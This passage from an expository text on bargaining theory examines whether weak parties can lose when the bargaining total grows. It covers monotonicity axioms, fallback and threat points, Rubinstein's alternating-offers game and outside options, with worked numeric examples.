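In *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, Chen and Maskin (1999) suggest one such scale. If each party can imagine its best possible outcome under any technology, its value can be set to 1 for everyone. Nobody then has to judge whether one party is better off than another, although choosing this scale is itself a judgement about how to treat them. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2020) doubt that avoiding comparisons is an advantage. They say the scale invariance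 behind the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions arguably rules out the comparisons people need to judge fairness.

### Growth through better production

Kalai's theorem assumes that a solution depends only on utilities. This excludes the most familiar rule, splitting a good in half, because half the good can be worth different amounts in two problems that have the same feasible set of utilities. Chen and Maskin dropped this assumption. In their model, two people divide a fixed stock of inputs, and each then uses their share to produce something privately. The rule may take account of who is productive at what.

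Suppose a bargaining solution must meet three conditions: the outcome is Pareto efficient, two people with identical utility functions get the same utility, and nobody loses when technology improves. The last condition, called technological monotonicity, is weaker than strong monotonicity because it applies only when neither person's own technology has become worse. Even so, only the egalitarian solution meets all three.

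An equal split would also meet the three conditions if there were only one good and each extra unit of it were worth less than the last. The difficulty arises with increasing returns, because half the inputs may then be of little use to anyone. Suppose two people each own a machine that is worth 1 but runs only on the whole supply of fuel. Half the fuel is worthless to either of them, so they toss a coin for all of it, which is worth ½ on average to each. A natural rule is to start from an equal split and share equally any gains from moving away from it. Chen and Maskin point out that this rule cannot meet all three conditions.

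Suppose person 1 finds a machine that is also worth 1 but runs on half the fuel. The equal split now gives person 1 everything they want and person 2 nothing. Person 2 could gain only at person 1's expense, so there is no joint gain left to share. The improvement in person 1's machine therefore reduces person 2's payoff from ½ to 0. The egalitarian solution would still toss the coin.

When one person becomes more productive, sometimes only the other benefits. In an example that Moulin calls the slavery of the talented, two people each have 20 hours to divide between growing corn and leisure. A person's utility is the smaller of their hours of leisure and their units of corn. When both grow one unit an hour, each works 10 hours and has a utility of 10. If the first person's output per hour then doubles, the Nash solution still has that person work 10 hours for a utility of 10, while the other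 works only 5 hours and has a utility of 15. A rule that maximised the sum of utilities would make the talented person work more than 13 hours, for a utility of 6.7, and let the other do no work. The egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would give both people a utility of 12.

### Monotonicity against a guaranteed minimum

Moulin and Thomson (1988) proved in *Can everyone benefit from growth?* that when there are several goods to divide, no Pareto-optimal rule can both guarantee everyone at least the utility of an equal share of each good and be resource-monotonic, meaning that no one loses when there is more to divide. A weak party might care more about the guaranteed minimum than about never losing ground.

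The farm and the village illustrate the conflict. With 3 units of tractor time, the farm can use no more than 3 units of fuel, so any efficient agreement gives the village at least 9. With 12 units of tractor time, an equal share of everything would give the farm 6 units of fuel and 6 of tractor time. The guarantee therefore entitles the farm to a utility of 6 and leaves the village at most 6. Any efficient rule with this guarantee must cut the village's payoff by at least 3 units when tractor time rises from 3 to 12.

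According to Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, the conflict remains even if each party is promised only the utility of a small percentage of all the goods, however small, as long as it is above zero. Suppose the promise is 1%, and tractor time starts at 0.1 units. An efficient rule then gives the village at least 11.9 units of fuel. After tractor time rises to 12, the farm is entitled to 0.12 units of fuel, so the village can have at most 11.88, less than before. Moulin and Thomson also found that efficiency and resource monotonicity conflict with another minimal fairness requirement, that nobody should receive more of every good than someone else.

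The egalitarian solution does not provide the guarantee. It leaves the village with 3 units of fuel when tractor time is scarce, although half the fuel would have given it 6. In this example the village never does better under the egalitarian solution than under the Nash solution. Before the growth it gets 3 units under the egalitarian solution and 9 under the Nash solution, and afterwards it gets 6 under either.

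These impossibility proofs rely on goods that someone must use in nearly fixed proportions, like fuel and tractors. Thomson reports that the conflict can disappear when goods are close enough substitutes. Under suitable conditions, more goods will not hurt anyone if the parties start with equal shares and trade at market prices. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, study the simplest case, in which each unit of a good has a fixed value to each party. They count resource monotonicity as a reason to prefer this market outcome to an egalitarian rule. With such utilities, the market outcome also maximises the product of the parties' utilities, so more goods will not hurt anyone under the Nash solution either. A weak party is at greater risk from growth in a good that makes its opponent want more of what the weak party already has.

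### Three or more parties

With three parties, an efficient rule cannot be expected to satisfy even restricted monotonicity. Suppose three friends watch a film together every week. Parties 2 and 3 like film A, and parties 1 and 3 like film B. A film is worth 1 to anyone who likes it and 0 to anyone else, and the friends can alternate between films. Party 3 likes both, so every efficient plan gives party 3 a utility of 1.

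Film C comes out, and it suits parties 1 and 2. The three friends are now in identical positions, so under an efficient and symmetric rule they watch each film a third of the time and each get 2/3. Party 3 has lost a third of its utility, although each friend's ideal payoff was 1 both before and after the film came out. Roth used a feasible set of this form to prove that no solution for three or more parties is Pareto optimal, symmetric and restrictedly monotonic.

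Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar (2015), in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions*, showed that the result holds without symmetry. In the film example, however the friends divide their time among the three films, at least one of them gets less than 1, even if the plan favours one friend over the others. Suppose the film that this person dislikes had never come out. The other two films both suit this person, so every efficient plan would have given them 1. The release of the third film therefore makes them worse off.

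The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has another problem with more than two parties. With only films A and B available, no mixture gives all three friends the same fraction of their ideal payoffs. As Roth noted, the formula then gives everyone 0. If party 3 could throw utility away, the formula would give each friend ½, even though party 3 could have 1 without reducing the others' payoffs. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives a milder example, in which the solution is (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) although (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) is feasible.

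Applying leximin to each party's fraction of its ideal payoff removes this waste, but party 3 then falls from 1 to 2/3 when film C appears. Moulin describes a similar loss with tennis racquets. Ann enjoys hitting a ball against a wall, while Bob and Chris want an opponent. When there is only one racquet, Ann gets it and can play all the time. Once there is a second, the three possible pairs take turns, and she plays only two thirds of the time.

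When payoffs are measured on a common, fixed scale, leximin still gives the weak some protection. The old agreement remains available after an expansion, so the lowest payoff cannot fall. An individual's payoff may fall, but not below the previous lowest payoff. The Nash solution can reduce the lowest payoff, as it does from 0.75 to 0.70 in the example with corners at (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0.7).

The strict egalitarian solution remains strongly monotonic with any number of parties, but with more waste. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extends it to games in which coalitions can form.

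### Is it fair to demand that nobody lose?

Thomson bases the case for monotonicity on solidarity, the principle that if circumstances change and nobody in particular is responsible, everyone should gain or lose together. Chen and Maskin add the practical reason that people who expect to lose from an improvement may try to prevent it. A village with a third of the bargaining weight would gain 5 units of fuel by wrecking 9 units of the farm's tractor time. The talented corn grower has no reason to learn or reveal a faster method.

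However, strong monotonicity protects people in some odd cases. Chen and Maskin describe two people who share one unit of a good equally. The second person's half is worth ¾ to them. Then the first person becomes twice as productive, while the second becomes less productive and gets only ½ from half a unit. The feasible set of utilities has expanded, because the first person's progress outweighs the second's decline. Strong monotonicity therefore forbids any loss to the second person, even though their own technology got worse and they still hold half of the good.

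The village's complaint is also weaker than it looks. It had 9 units of fuel because the farm lacked tractors. The highest total utility the two could reach stayed at 12 after the extra tractor time, so the farm could gain only what the village gave up. Party 2 has a better complaint in the example where its payoff fell from 0.75 to 0.70. For every positive payoff to party 1, the most that party 2 could get had risen, and the parties could have agreed on 0.77 each. Individual monotonicity rules out party 2's loss but allows the village's, which makes it a more reasonable requirement than strong monotonicity.

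The parties could also rule out losses by treating the old agreement as the least that each may receive. Some efficient agreement always respects this floor, but the division then depends on the order in which opportunities arose. If tractor time starts at 3 units and rises to 12, the village keeps its 9 units of fuel and the farm gains nothing. If there were 12 units from the start, each would get 6. Kalai's egalitarian solution avoids this problem because giving both parties equal gains at each stage leads to the same result as bargaining over everything at once. Under the Nash solution, a floor helps a weak party whose good years came first but limits the gains of one whose opportunities came late.

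## What if growth also changes what each side can do without an agreement?

The monotonicity axioms hold the disagreement payoffs, or fallbacks, fixed. If growth also improves the strong party's fallback, the weak party can end up worse off even under the egalitarian solution, like the party in the opening example whose payoff fell from 30 units to 20.

With linear utility on a common scale, each party gets its fallback plus half the net surplus. If dW is the weak party's fallback and dS the strong party's, the weak party receives

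dW + (S − dW − dS) / 2 = (S + dW − dS) / 2

Suppose a firm and its workers produce 100 together, the firm could produce 60 without them, and the workers have no fallback. The workers then get 20. The table shows what they get after several kinds of growth.

| | Total | Firm's fallback | Workers' payoff | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20% |
| Fallback stays the same | 200 | 60 | 70 | 35% |
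| Fallback grows in proportion | 200 | 120 | 40 | 20% |
| Fallback grows faster than the total | 200 | 140 | 30 | 15% |
| Fallback grows by more units than the total | 180 | 150 | 15 | 8% |

The weak party loses when the strong party's fallback rises by more than the combined rise in the total and the weak party's own fallback. In the bottom row, the total rises by 80 and the firm's fallback by 90, so the workers lose half the difference, or 5. The weak party's share of the total is ½ − (dS − dW) / 2S, which falls whenever the gap between the two fallbacks grows by a larger percentage than the total. Raising both fallbacks by the same amount changes neither the gap nor the division.

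A weak party can also lose because growth destroys its fallback. Suppose the total rises from 100 to 110 while the weak party's fallback drops from 20 to 0, as when a new factory ruins the trade its workers used to live by. If the strong party's fallback stays at 60, the weak party's payoff falls from 30 to 25. The net surplus rises from 20 to 50, so the weak party can end up worse off even when the gain from agreement grows.

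Unequal bargaining weights change the size of these effects. If the workers had a weight of 0.2 and no fallback, they would get 8 before growth and 6 in the bottom row. A party that wants little is better protected. If it has no fallback and wants only 10 units, it gets all 10 in every row of the table under the Nash solution, and between 7.5 and 9.3 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The formula also assumes that the parties split what an agreement adds to their fallbacks, but an outside option may only set the minimum a party will accept.

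### When one party's fallback improves

In *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, Thomson (1987) studied what happens when one party's fallback improves and the feasible set stays the same. Under all three solutions, that party never loses, whatever the shape of the utilities. With two parties and an efficient agreement, the other party therefore cannot gain. With three or more parties, others sometimes gain too under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, but not under the egalitarian solution.

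A weak party can benefit when someone who wants the same thing gets a better fallback. For example, three housemates choose a heating level t between 0 and 1. Ann and Ben like warmth and have utility t, while Cat prefers the cold and has utility 1 − t. If they cannot agree, they all get 0. The Nash solution maximises t × t × (1 − t), which gives a level of 0.67. Ann then buys a heater for her room, which raises her fallback to 0.5. The Nash level rises to 0.79, so Ben is warmer although his own fallback has not improved.

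Under the egalitarian solution, each housemate starts with 0.5. After Ann buys the heater, the level rises to 0.75, and Ann gets 0.75 while the others get 0.25 each. Ben would have to throw away half a unit of comfort to keep his gain equal to Cat's.

Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, defends a condition that leads to this result. The condition says that when one party's fallback improves and another's gets worse, the first must not lose, the second must not gain, and nobody else may gain more than the first or lose more than the second. With three or more parties, the egalitarian solution is the only continuous, weakly Pareto-optimal solution that meets this condition and gives everyone at least their fallback. Under that solution, when one party's fallback improves, everyone else loses equally. Ben therefore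 ends up worse off in a warmer flat, even though limiting the effects on bystanders sounds fair.

### Fighting as the fallback

In some disputes, the sides will fight over the whole amount if they can't agree. Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that each side's share of a compromise then depends mainly on its chance of winning the fight, which may be roughly proportional to its resources. He acknowledges that this conflicts with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say, but sees no way to avoid the conflict.

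Suppose the weak side has a 20% chance of winning and a fight would destroy 10% of the total. On average, fighting would give the weak side 18% of the total and the strong side 72%. An agreement saves the other 10%, which the two sides split equally, so the weak side receives 23%. This share is the same whatever the total, as long as the odds and the percentage destroyed don't change.

If a fight would destroy half the total, the weak side's share would be 35%, because the likely winner loses more from the destruction. If a fight always destroyed 10 units, the weak side would get 23 units out of 100 but 203 out of 1,000, and as the total grew, its share would fall toward 20%, its chance of winning. Growth can also change the odds. If a fight destroyed 10% of the total, and the total rose from 100 to 150 while the weak side's chance of winning fell to 10%, it would get 21 units instead of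 23, or 14% of the new total.

A side that expects its chances to improve may do better to wait. Tomasik would not want the small movement to reduce wild-animal suffering to settle early for too little, because he thinks it could grow a lot. He compares this to a start-up deciding whether to sell, and notes that waiting can go wrong. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

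The sides also have to roughly agree on the odds of winning a fight. If the weak side thought it had a 40% chance and the strong side thought it had an 80% chance, they would expect 36 and 72 units out of 100 from fighting. No agreement could give both sides that much, and proportional growth would not help.

If the sides want opposite things, do not mind risk and lose nothing by fighting, a compromise offers them no gain. In Tomasik's main example, both sides can gain because their values only partly conflict. Deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in it, even at the expense of wild habitats. The welfarists could concentrate on the animals that matter least to the ecologists, such as many insects. Tomasik scores victory as 100 for each side and defeat as 0, and assumes the ecologists can get 100 − w²/100 when the welfarists get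 w. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the Nash solution gives them about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Compared with what they could expect from fighting, the welfarists gain about 14 points and the ecologists about 8.

A weak side can also get more than its power suggests if it can offer something the stronger side wants. In another of Tomasik's examples, one side wants only paperclips and has twice the power of the other, which wants only staples. They would split the material two to one. Then someone invents a staple that can hold paperclips, and the staple side can offer to use it in return for more material. If each unit of material used for staples also supplies half a unit's worth of paperclips, the Nash solution gives the staple side half the material instead of a third. The paperclip side also gains, getting 75% of what it could get by winning instead of 67%.

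### Choosing a threat

So far the fallbacks have been fixed, but a party can often choose what it will do if talks fail. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's earlier model to include threats. Each party first announces what it will do if talks fail, and must then do it if they do. The two threats determine the disagreement payoffs, and the parties then apply the Nash solution. Each party therefore chooses the threat that will get it the best agreement, even if carrying out the threat would hurt that party.

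If the parties can pay each other money, the formula (S + dW − dS) / 2 shows which threat is best. Threats do not change S, the total the parties can reach together, so the weak party wants to make dW − dS as large as possible and the strong party wants to make it as small as possible. Either party gains by giving up $1 of its own fallback if doing so lowers the other's by more than $1.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, call the result the cooperative-competitive, or coco, value. If u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs, player 1's coco value is

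½ × max(u₁ + u₂) + ½ × val(u₁ − u₂)

and player 2's is the same with a minus sign in the middle. The first term is half of the most they can earn together. In the second, val is the value of a contest in which player 1 tries to maximise the difference between their payoffs and player 2 tries to minimise it. The major solutions for games with threats all give this answer when side payments are possible.

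In their example, two hot-dog sellers choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The strong seller makes $3 per customer and the weak seller makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally. The table lists the strong seller's profit first.

| | Weak seller at the airport | Weak seller at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Strong seller at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
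| Strong seller at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both sellers go to the beach, where the stronger one earns $300 and the weak one $100. The most they can earn together is $680, with the weak seller at the airport. Going to the beach is also the best threat for both, and it leaves their earnings $200 apart. The coco values are half the total plus or minus half that difference, which gives the stronger seller 340 + 100 = $440 and the weak seller 340 − 100 = $240. The weak seller gets this $240 by earning $80 at the airport and receiving $160 from the stronger seller.

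If the strong seller's profit per customer doubles, the best total rises by $600, from $680 to $1,280, and what the strong seller can earn without an agreement rises by $300. The weak seller gets half of the other $300, so its payoff rises from $240 to $390, but its share of the total falls from 35% to 30%.

Weak parties can make threats too. Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, describe a weak seller who makes only 20 cents per hot dog but has a perfect weather forecast. Without an agreement, this seller would go to the beach on sunny days and to the airport otherwise, earning $10.30 on average while the other seller earns $88. The weak seller's best threat is to go to the airport every day, which would reduce its own earnings to $8 and the other seller's to $80. Together they could earn $182, and the threat raises the weak seller's share of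 that from about $52 to $55.

A strong party can do much more damage. In the first hot-dog game, suppose the strong seller could wreck the weak seller's cart, leaving itself with $280 and the weak seller with a loss of $300. Compared with both selling at the beach, carrying out this threat would cost the strong seller $20 and the weak seller $400. Under the coco value, half the difference, $190, moves from the weak seller to the strong one. The weak seller then gets $50, less than the $100 it would earn if they never negotiated. Kalai and Kalai note that the coco value can have this effect.

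Greater power to do harm therefore improves a party's bargaining position just as a better fallback does. If a new technology adds 100 to the total but also lets the strong party threaten 150 more in damage without harming itself, the weak party loses 25. This gives parties a reason to spend money on weapons they never intend to use, and parties with opposed values a reason to prepare whatever the other side most dislikes.

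### Making threats count for less

The coco value rewards threats because one of its axioms requires that a new option never lower its owner's payoff. Kalai and Kalai argue that an arbitrator should reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them. But extra options can weaken a bargainer. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car cannot turn will win against any sensible opponent. Once that driver has a working steering wheel, the opponent can demand that they take turns swerving.

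The axiom treats the seller who can wreck the cart in a similar way. If this seller could only wreck the cart or accept a deal, the other seller would have good reason to pay. The axiom requires that the first seller get at least as much when they can also sell hot dogs. But their threat is much less believable if they would rather sell hot dogs than wreck the cart.

One alternative is to use an equilibrium as the fallback, in which each party does what is best for itself given what the other does. Wrecking the cart then has no effect, because the strong seller would earn $20 more by selling at the beach. The weak seller's payoff stays at $240.

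A defender of threats can reply that the strong seller could commit itself in advance, for example by paying someone to wreck the cart if talks fail. A policy can be worth adopting even if carrying it out would be a mistake, because it changes what the other side does. This is a serious reply for any party that can bind itself. But the weak seller could also commit itself never to pay, and if both did so, the cart would be wrecked. A more practical suggestion is to base the fallback on what happens when talks fail, but this is hard to observe when talks usually succeed.

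The equilibrium rule has other problems. Many games have several equilibria, and in chicken each driver would choose a different one as the fallback. A small change in what a party wants can also change the outcome sharply. The weak seller gets $240 if wrecking the cart would cost the strong seller $1, but only $39.50 if the strong seller would gain $1 from it, because wrecking the cart then becomes the equilibrium.

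Another rule avoids this jump by averaging each party's payoff over the two possible orders of moving. In each order, the first mover commits to an action and pays the other just enough to cooperate with it. The second mover then keeps any further gains from full cooperation.

If the strong seller moves first, it goes to the beach. The weak seller could earn $100 there, so the strong seller pays it $20 to earn $80 at the airport instead. If the weak seller moves first, it also goes to the beach. The strong seller could earn $300 there but only $240 at the airport, so the weak seller pays it $60 to go to the airport and keeps $140. The weak seller averages $120 across the two cases.

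| Weak seller's payoff | Original game | Strong seller can wreck the cart | Strong seller's profit per customer doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coco value | $240 | $50 | $390 |
| Equal split from equilibrium | $240 | $240 | $390 |
| Average of moving first and second | $120 | $120 | $100 |

Under the averaging rule, the strong seller gains nothing from being able to wreck the cart, because wrecking it lowers the total by more than it lowers what the weak seller could earn alone. But if the strong seller could commit to wrecking the cart only when the weak seller goes to the beach, the strong seller would no longer need to pay the $20, and the weak seller's average would fall to $110.

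Yet under this rule the weak seller gets only half of its original coco value, and growth leaves it worse off. After the strong seller's profit per customer doubles, the strong seller would lose $120 by leaving the beach, while the weak seller would gain only $100 from having the beach to itself. The weak seller can no longer pay the strong seller to leave, and gets $100 whichever of them moves first. Its payoff falls from $120 to $100, although the total has almost doubled.

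## Does it matter that the parties take turns making offers?

Taking turns matters because a party that refuses an offer has to wait, and the party that loses more by waiting settles for less. In the standard model, the less patient party gets a fixed percentage of any total. But if both sides expect the total to grow while they bargain, the less patient party's share shrinks. If each round of delay costs a fixed sum, the weaker party's payoff may not depend on the total. In these models, a better fallback changes the agreement only in some cases.

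### Rubinstein's game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model in 1982. One party proposes a division of the total, S, and the other accepts or refuses. If it refuses, a round passes and it makes the next proposal. The number of rounds is unlimited, and if the parties never agree, both get nothing. Each party has a discount factor, the value today of receiving one unit a round later. Suppose the strong party's is 0.95, the weak party's is 0.80, and the strong party proposes first.

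If a party could bind itself to a demand, almost any division would be possible. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, note that when one side commits to holding out for some share, the other can do no better than accept the rest. Rubinstein ruled out such threats by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each party's plan is best for it at every stage, including stages the game never reaches.

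*ECO2030*, a set of lecture notes (Osborne, 2018), builds up to the solution from shorter games. If the strong party makes a single offer and the game then ends, the weak party gets nothing, because it would also get nothing by refusing. In a game of two rounds, the weak party makes the last offer and could take everything. Getting everything in the second round is worth 80% of the total to the weak party in the first, so the strong party has to offer 80% at the start. The same reasoning gives the weak party 4% in a game of three rounds and 65% in a game of four. The advantage of making the last offer fades as the game gets longer, and the weak party gets 17.0% with 40 rounds and 16.6% with 41.

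Without a last round, the parties face the same situation every time the same one proposes. Let x be the strong party's share when it proposes, and y the weak party's share when it proposes. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

1 − x = 0.80y and 1 − y = 0.95x

The solution is x = 0.833 and y = 0.208. The strong party offers 16.7% and the weak party accepts immediately, because the 20.8% it could claim a round later is worth only 16.7% now. If δS and δW are the strong and weak parties' discount factors, the weak party's share is

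δW(1 − δS) / (1 − δSδW)

The total does not appear in this formula, so the weak party gets 16.7 units out of 100 and 167 out of 1,000. Its share would change only if the total affected its patience. For example, if its discount factor rose to 0.90 when the total was large, it would get 31%.

Binmore and colleagues give a short proof by Shaked and Sutton that there is no other equilibrium. Let m be the smallest share the strong party gets in any equilibrium when it proposes. When the weak party proposes, the strong party can refuse and wait for something worth at least 0.95m, so the weak party keeps at most 1 − 0.95m. One round earlier, the weak party would therefore accept anything above 0.80(1 − 0.95m). So m is at least 1 − 0.80(1 − 0.95m), which means it is at least 0.833. A similar argument shows that the strong party's largest possible share when it proposes is at most 0.833.

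Part of the weak party's disadvantage comes from going second. If the rounds become very short while each party's patience per day stays the same, the order stops mattering and the weak party gets 18.7%. The parties' shares are then inversely proportional to their discount rates, which measure how quickly a delayed payoff loses value to each of them.

This game involves no risk, so the shape of a party's utility function affects bargaining only by changing how willing the party is to wait. Someone with utility √x and a discount factor of 0.90 makes the same choices as someone with linear utility and a discount factor of 0.81. A party for whom extra units quickly lose value therefore bargains like an impatient one.

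### When delay costs a fixed amount

Rubinstein also studied parties that pay a fixed cost for each round of delay, such as a lawyer's fee, and do not discount the future. If each round costs the strong party 1 unit and the weak party 3, the strong party takes everything when it proposes. When the weak party proposes, it keeps 1 unit, because the strong party would lose that much by waiting a round to take everything.

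The weak party accepts an offer of nothing because, if it refused, it would lose 3 units by waiting and get only 1 in the next round. It ends up with 1 unit if it makes the first offer and 0 if the other party does, whether the total is 100 units or 1,000. In this version the weak party gains nothing from growth, because a larger total does not change what either side loses by waiting.

A small change in costs can reverse the outcome. If the weak party could cut its cost from 1.01 to 0.99, just below the other side's, it would go from getting almost nothing to getting almost everything. Growth could have the same effect by raising the other side's cost, for example if a strike at a larger factory cost its owner more per day. When the costs are exactly equal, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the parties reject offers before agreeing. Real negotiations rarely depend so heavily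 on a small difference in costs, which is a reason to treat this version as an extreme case.

### If the total grows while they talk

In Rubinstein's game with discounting, growth before the talks start doesn't reduce the weak party's share, but growth that continues until the parties agree does. If the total grows 4% per round, a party that refuses an offer will bargain over 4% more in the next round. This multiplies both discount factors by 1.04, to 0.988 and 0.832. The strong party's loss from waiting a round drops from 5% to 1.2%, while the weak party's drops only from 20% to 16.8%. The formula then gives the weak party 5.6% of the total.

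The parties still agree in the first round, so the total never grows, but the prospect of growth reduces the weak party's payoff by two thirds. It gets 5.6 units out of 100, the same amount it would get from a fixed total of 34.

| Growth per round | Effective discount factors, strong and weak | Weak party's share | Its share if both had a discount factor of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4% | 0.912 and 0.768 | 22.6% | 43.4% |
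| 0% | 0.950 and 0.800 | 16.7% | 44.4% |
| 2% | 0.969 and 0.816 | 12.1% | 44.9% |
| 4% | 0.988 and 0.832 | 5.6% | 45.4% |
| 5% | 0.998 and 0.840 | 1.3% | 45.7% |

The last column shows that growth hurts the weak party only because the other side is more patient. When both are equally impatient, growth slightly helps whoever responds first, because the responder loses less by refusing. When their patience differs, the weak party's share reaches zero at growth of about 5.3%, the rate at which the strong party no longer loses anything by waiting. Temporary growth hurts the weak party less. If the total grows by 4% for ten rounds and then stops, the weak party gets 9.8%.

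Breccia (2006), in *Sequential Bargaining in a Stochastic Environment*, studied an entrepreneur and a union who bargain over the wage for a new project. The project's cash flow fluctuates around a growing trend, and the entrepreneur must pay a fixed cost to start it. When offers follow each other quickly, the growth rate is subtracted from both sides' discount rates. If those rates are 5% for the entrepreneur and 22% for the union, the union gets 19% of the project's value before costs when there is no growth, but only 5% when the trend is 4%. It still bears 19% of the starting cost, so at 4% growth it gains only if the project is worth at least 3.5 times that cost.

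In Breccia's model, the two sides wait until the cash flow reaches a certain level, and they wait longer than they would if they applied the Nash solution.

*A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information* (Merlo and Wilson, 1995) studies delay in a general model where both the total and the order of proposers can change at random. The condition for agreement is simplest when all parties have the same discount factor and linear utility. *Identification and Estimation of Stochastic Bargaining Models* (Merlo and Tang, 2011) states it for a version with a randomly chosen proposer each round. The parties agree as soon as the current total is at least as large as the discounted amount they can expect to share by waiting.

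Suppose the total is 100 now, will be either 60 or 180 in the next round with equal probability, and will stay there. With a discount factor of 0.90, waiting is worth 0.90 × 120 = 108, which is more than 100, so the parties wait. A weak party that proposes only 20% of the time receives 20% of the total on average. Waiting therefore gives it 12 or 36, worth 21.6 today on average, compared with 20 if the total stayed at 100. In this model, the weak party's position affects how much it gets but not when the parties agree.

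Waiting here benefits everyone. Merlo and Wilson (1997) proved in *Efficient delays in a stochastic model of bargaining* that the stationary equilibrium is efficient when the parties share a discount factor. Differences in patience can affect when the parties agree. Cripps (1998) found in *Markov Bargaining Games* that a buyer and a seller bargaining over a good of changing value delay agreement if the buyer is less patient.

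### How turn-taking leads to the Nash solution

Bargainers may agree because they are impatient or because they fear that the talks will collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that either motive leads to a Nash solution when the pressure to agree becomes very small, but that the disagreement point depends on the motive.

In one example, two parties that do not mind waiting bargain over a total of 100. After every refusal, there is a 10% chance that an outside event ends the talks for good, leaving the strong party with 60 and the weak party with nothing. The weak party gets 18.9 when the strong party proposes and 21.1 when the weak party proposes. If the chance of collapse is 1%, these amounts become 19.9 and 20.1. As that chance approaches zero, both amounts approach 20, which is what the weak party gets from splitting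 the difference.

The Nash product appears because a refusal reduces a party's expected gain over its breakdown payoff by 10%. Each party's gain under the other's proposal is therefore 90% of its gain under its own, so the product of the two gains is the same for both proposals, about 399. As the chance of collapse shrinks, the proposals converge from opposite sides on the agreement with the largest product, which here is 20 × 20 = 400. The argument also works when utility is curved.

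If the parties agree because they are impatient, the result is a weighted Nash solution. The weights are inversely proportional to the discount rates, which is one explanation of where bargaining weights come from. The disagreement payoffs are what the parties get while the talks continue, even if one of them would get 60 after the talks collapsed.

Both motives can be present. In the table below, the strong party's discount rate is 5% and the weak party's is 15%, except in the bottom row, where neither discounts the future. The strong party would get 60 if the talks collapsed, whatever the total, and neither party gets anything while the talks continue.

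| Reason to agree | Weak party's payoff, total of 100 | Weak party's payoff, total of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience alone | 25 | 50 |
| Impatience and a 10% rate of collapse | 22.5 | 60 |
| Risk of collapse alone | 20 | 70 |

As the total grows, the weak party's share stays at 25% if impatience drives the bargaining, but rises from 20% to 35% if the risk of collapse does. The workers' share rose in the same way in the earlier example, when the firm's fallback stayed at 60. The weak party therefore does better under the risk of collapse only when the total is large.

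The distinction matters in wage bargaining, where economists often use the jobs workers could find elsewhere as their disagreement payoff. Binmore and colleagues argue that the disagreement payoffs in a strike are what each side receives while it lasts. A larger strike fund would then raise the wage, but better jobs elsewhere would have no effect unless they paid more than the workers could get by staying.

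Other procedures lead to other solutions. In a model by Moulin, the parties bid probabilities for the right to propose first. If the responder rejects the winner's proposal, it can make a counter-proposal, which takes effect with the probability the winner bid. The responder can demand its ideal payoff, so a winner who bid 60% must offer the responder 60% of that payoff. A higher bidder therefore gives more away, and the bidding leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, where both parties get the same fraction of their ideal payoffs. Binmore and colleagues doubt that such an auction counts as bargaining in the ordinary sense.

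### Outside options

A fallback affects the negotiation differently depending on whether a party chooses to take it or is left with it when talks collapse. A higher breakdown payoff always helps a party, because any refusal might end the talks. But a party will choose to leave only if it can do better elsewhere. Osborne's notes show that if a party can leave after refusing an offer, its outside option has no effect unless the option is worth more than the party would get without it. If it is worth more, the other side has to match it but need not offer more.

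Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested this outside-option principle in an experiment and called it "deal me out". Suppose two equally patient parties make offers in quick succession over how to divide 100 units, and the strong party could get 60 elsewhere. Without that option, each would get 50. Because 60 is more than 50, the strong party's threat to leave is credible, so it gets 60 and the weak party gets 40. Splitting the difference would give the strong party 60 plus half of the remaining 40, leaving the weak party only 20.

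| Total | Weak party under deal-me-out | Weak party when splitting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 40 | 20 |
| 120 | 60 | 30 |
| 200 | 100 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 470 |

Under deal-me-out, the weak party gets S − 60 when the total surplus S is between 60 and 120, and S/2 above that. In that first range, the strong party gets 60, the value of its outside option, so every extra unit goes to the weak party. Above 120, half the total is worth more than the outside option, so the option no longer affects the split.

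The weak party can also lose more when the strong party's outside option improves. If the total rises from 100 to 180 and the strong party's outside option rises from 60 to 150, the weak party's share falls from 40 to 30. In the earlier example with the same numbers, the weak party lost only half as much when the parties split the difference. But if the total is 200, the strong party's option can rise from 60 to 100 without reducing the weak party's share.

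A weak party's outside option can keep its payoff flat while the total grows. Suppose the discount factors are again 0.95 and 0.80, and the weak party could get 10 units elsewhere. It gets 10 units whether the total is 20 or 60, because one sixth of the total is no more than it could get by leaving. Its payoff starts to rise only when the total passes 60, so the strong party takes all of the growth up to that point.

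Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend the distinction to groups that can walk away together. What a group could get by leaving limits the agreement but is not subtracted from the total before the parties divide it.

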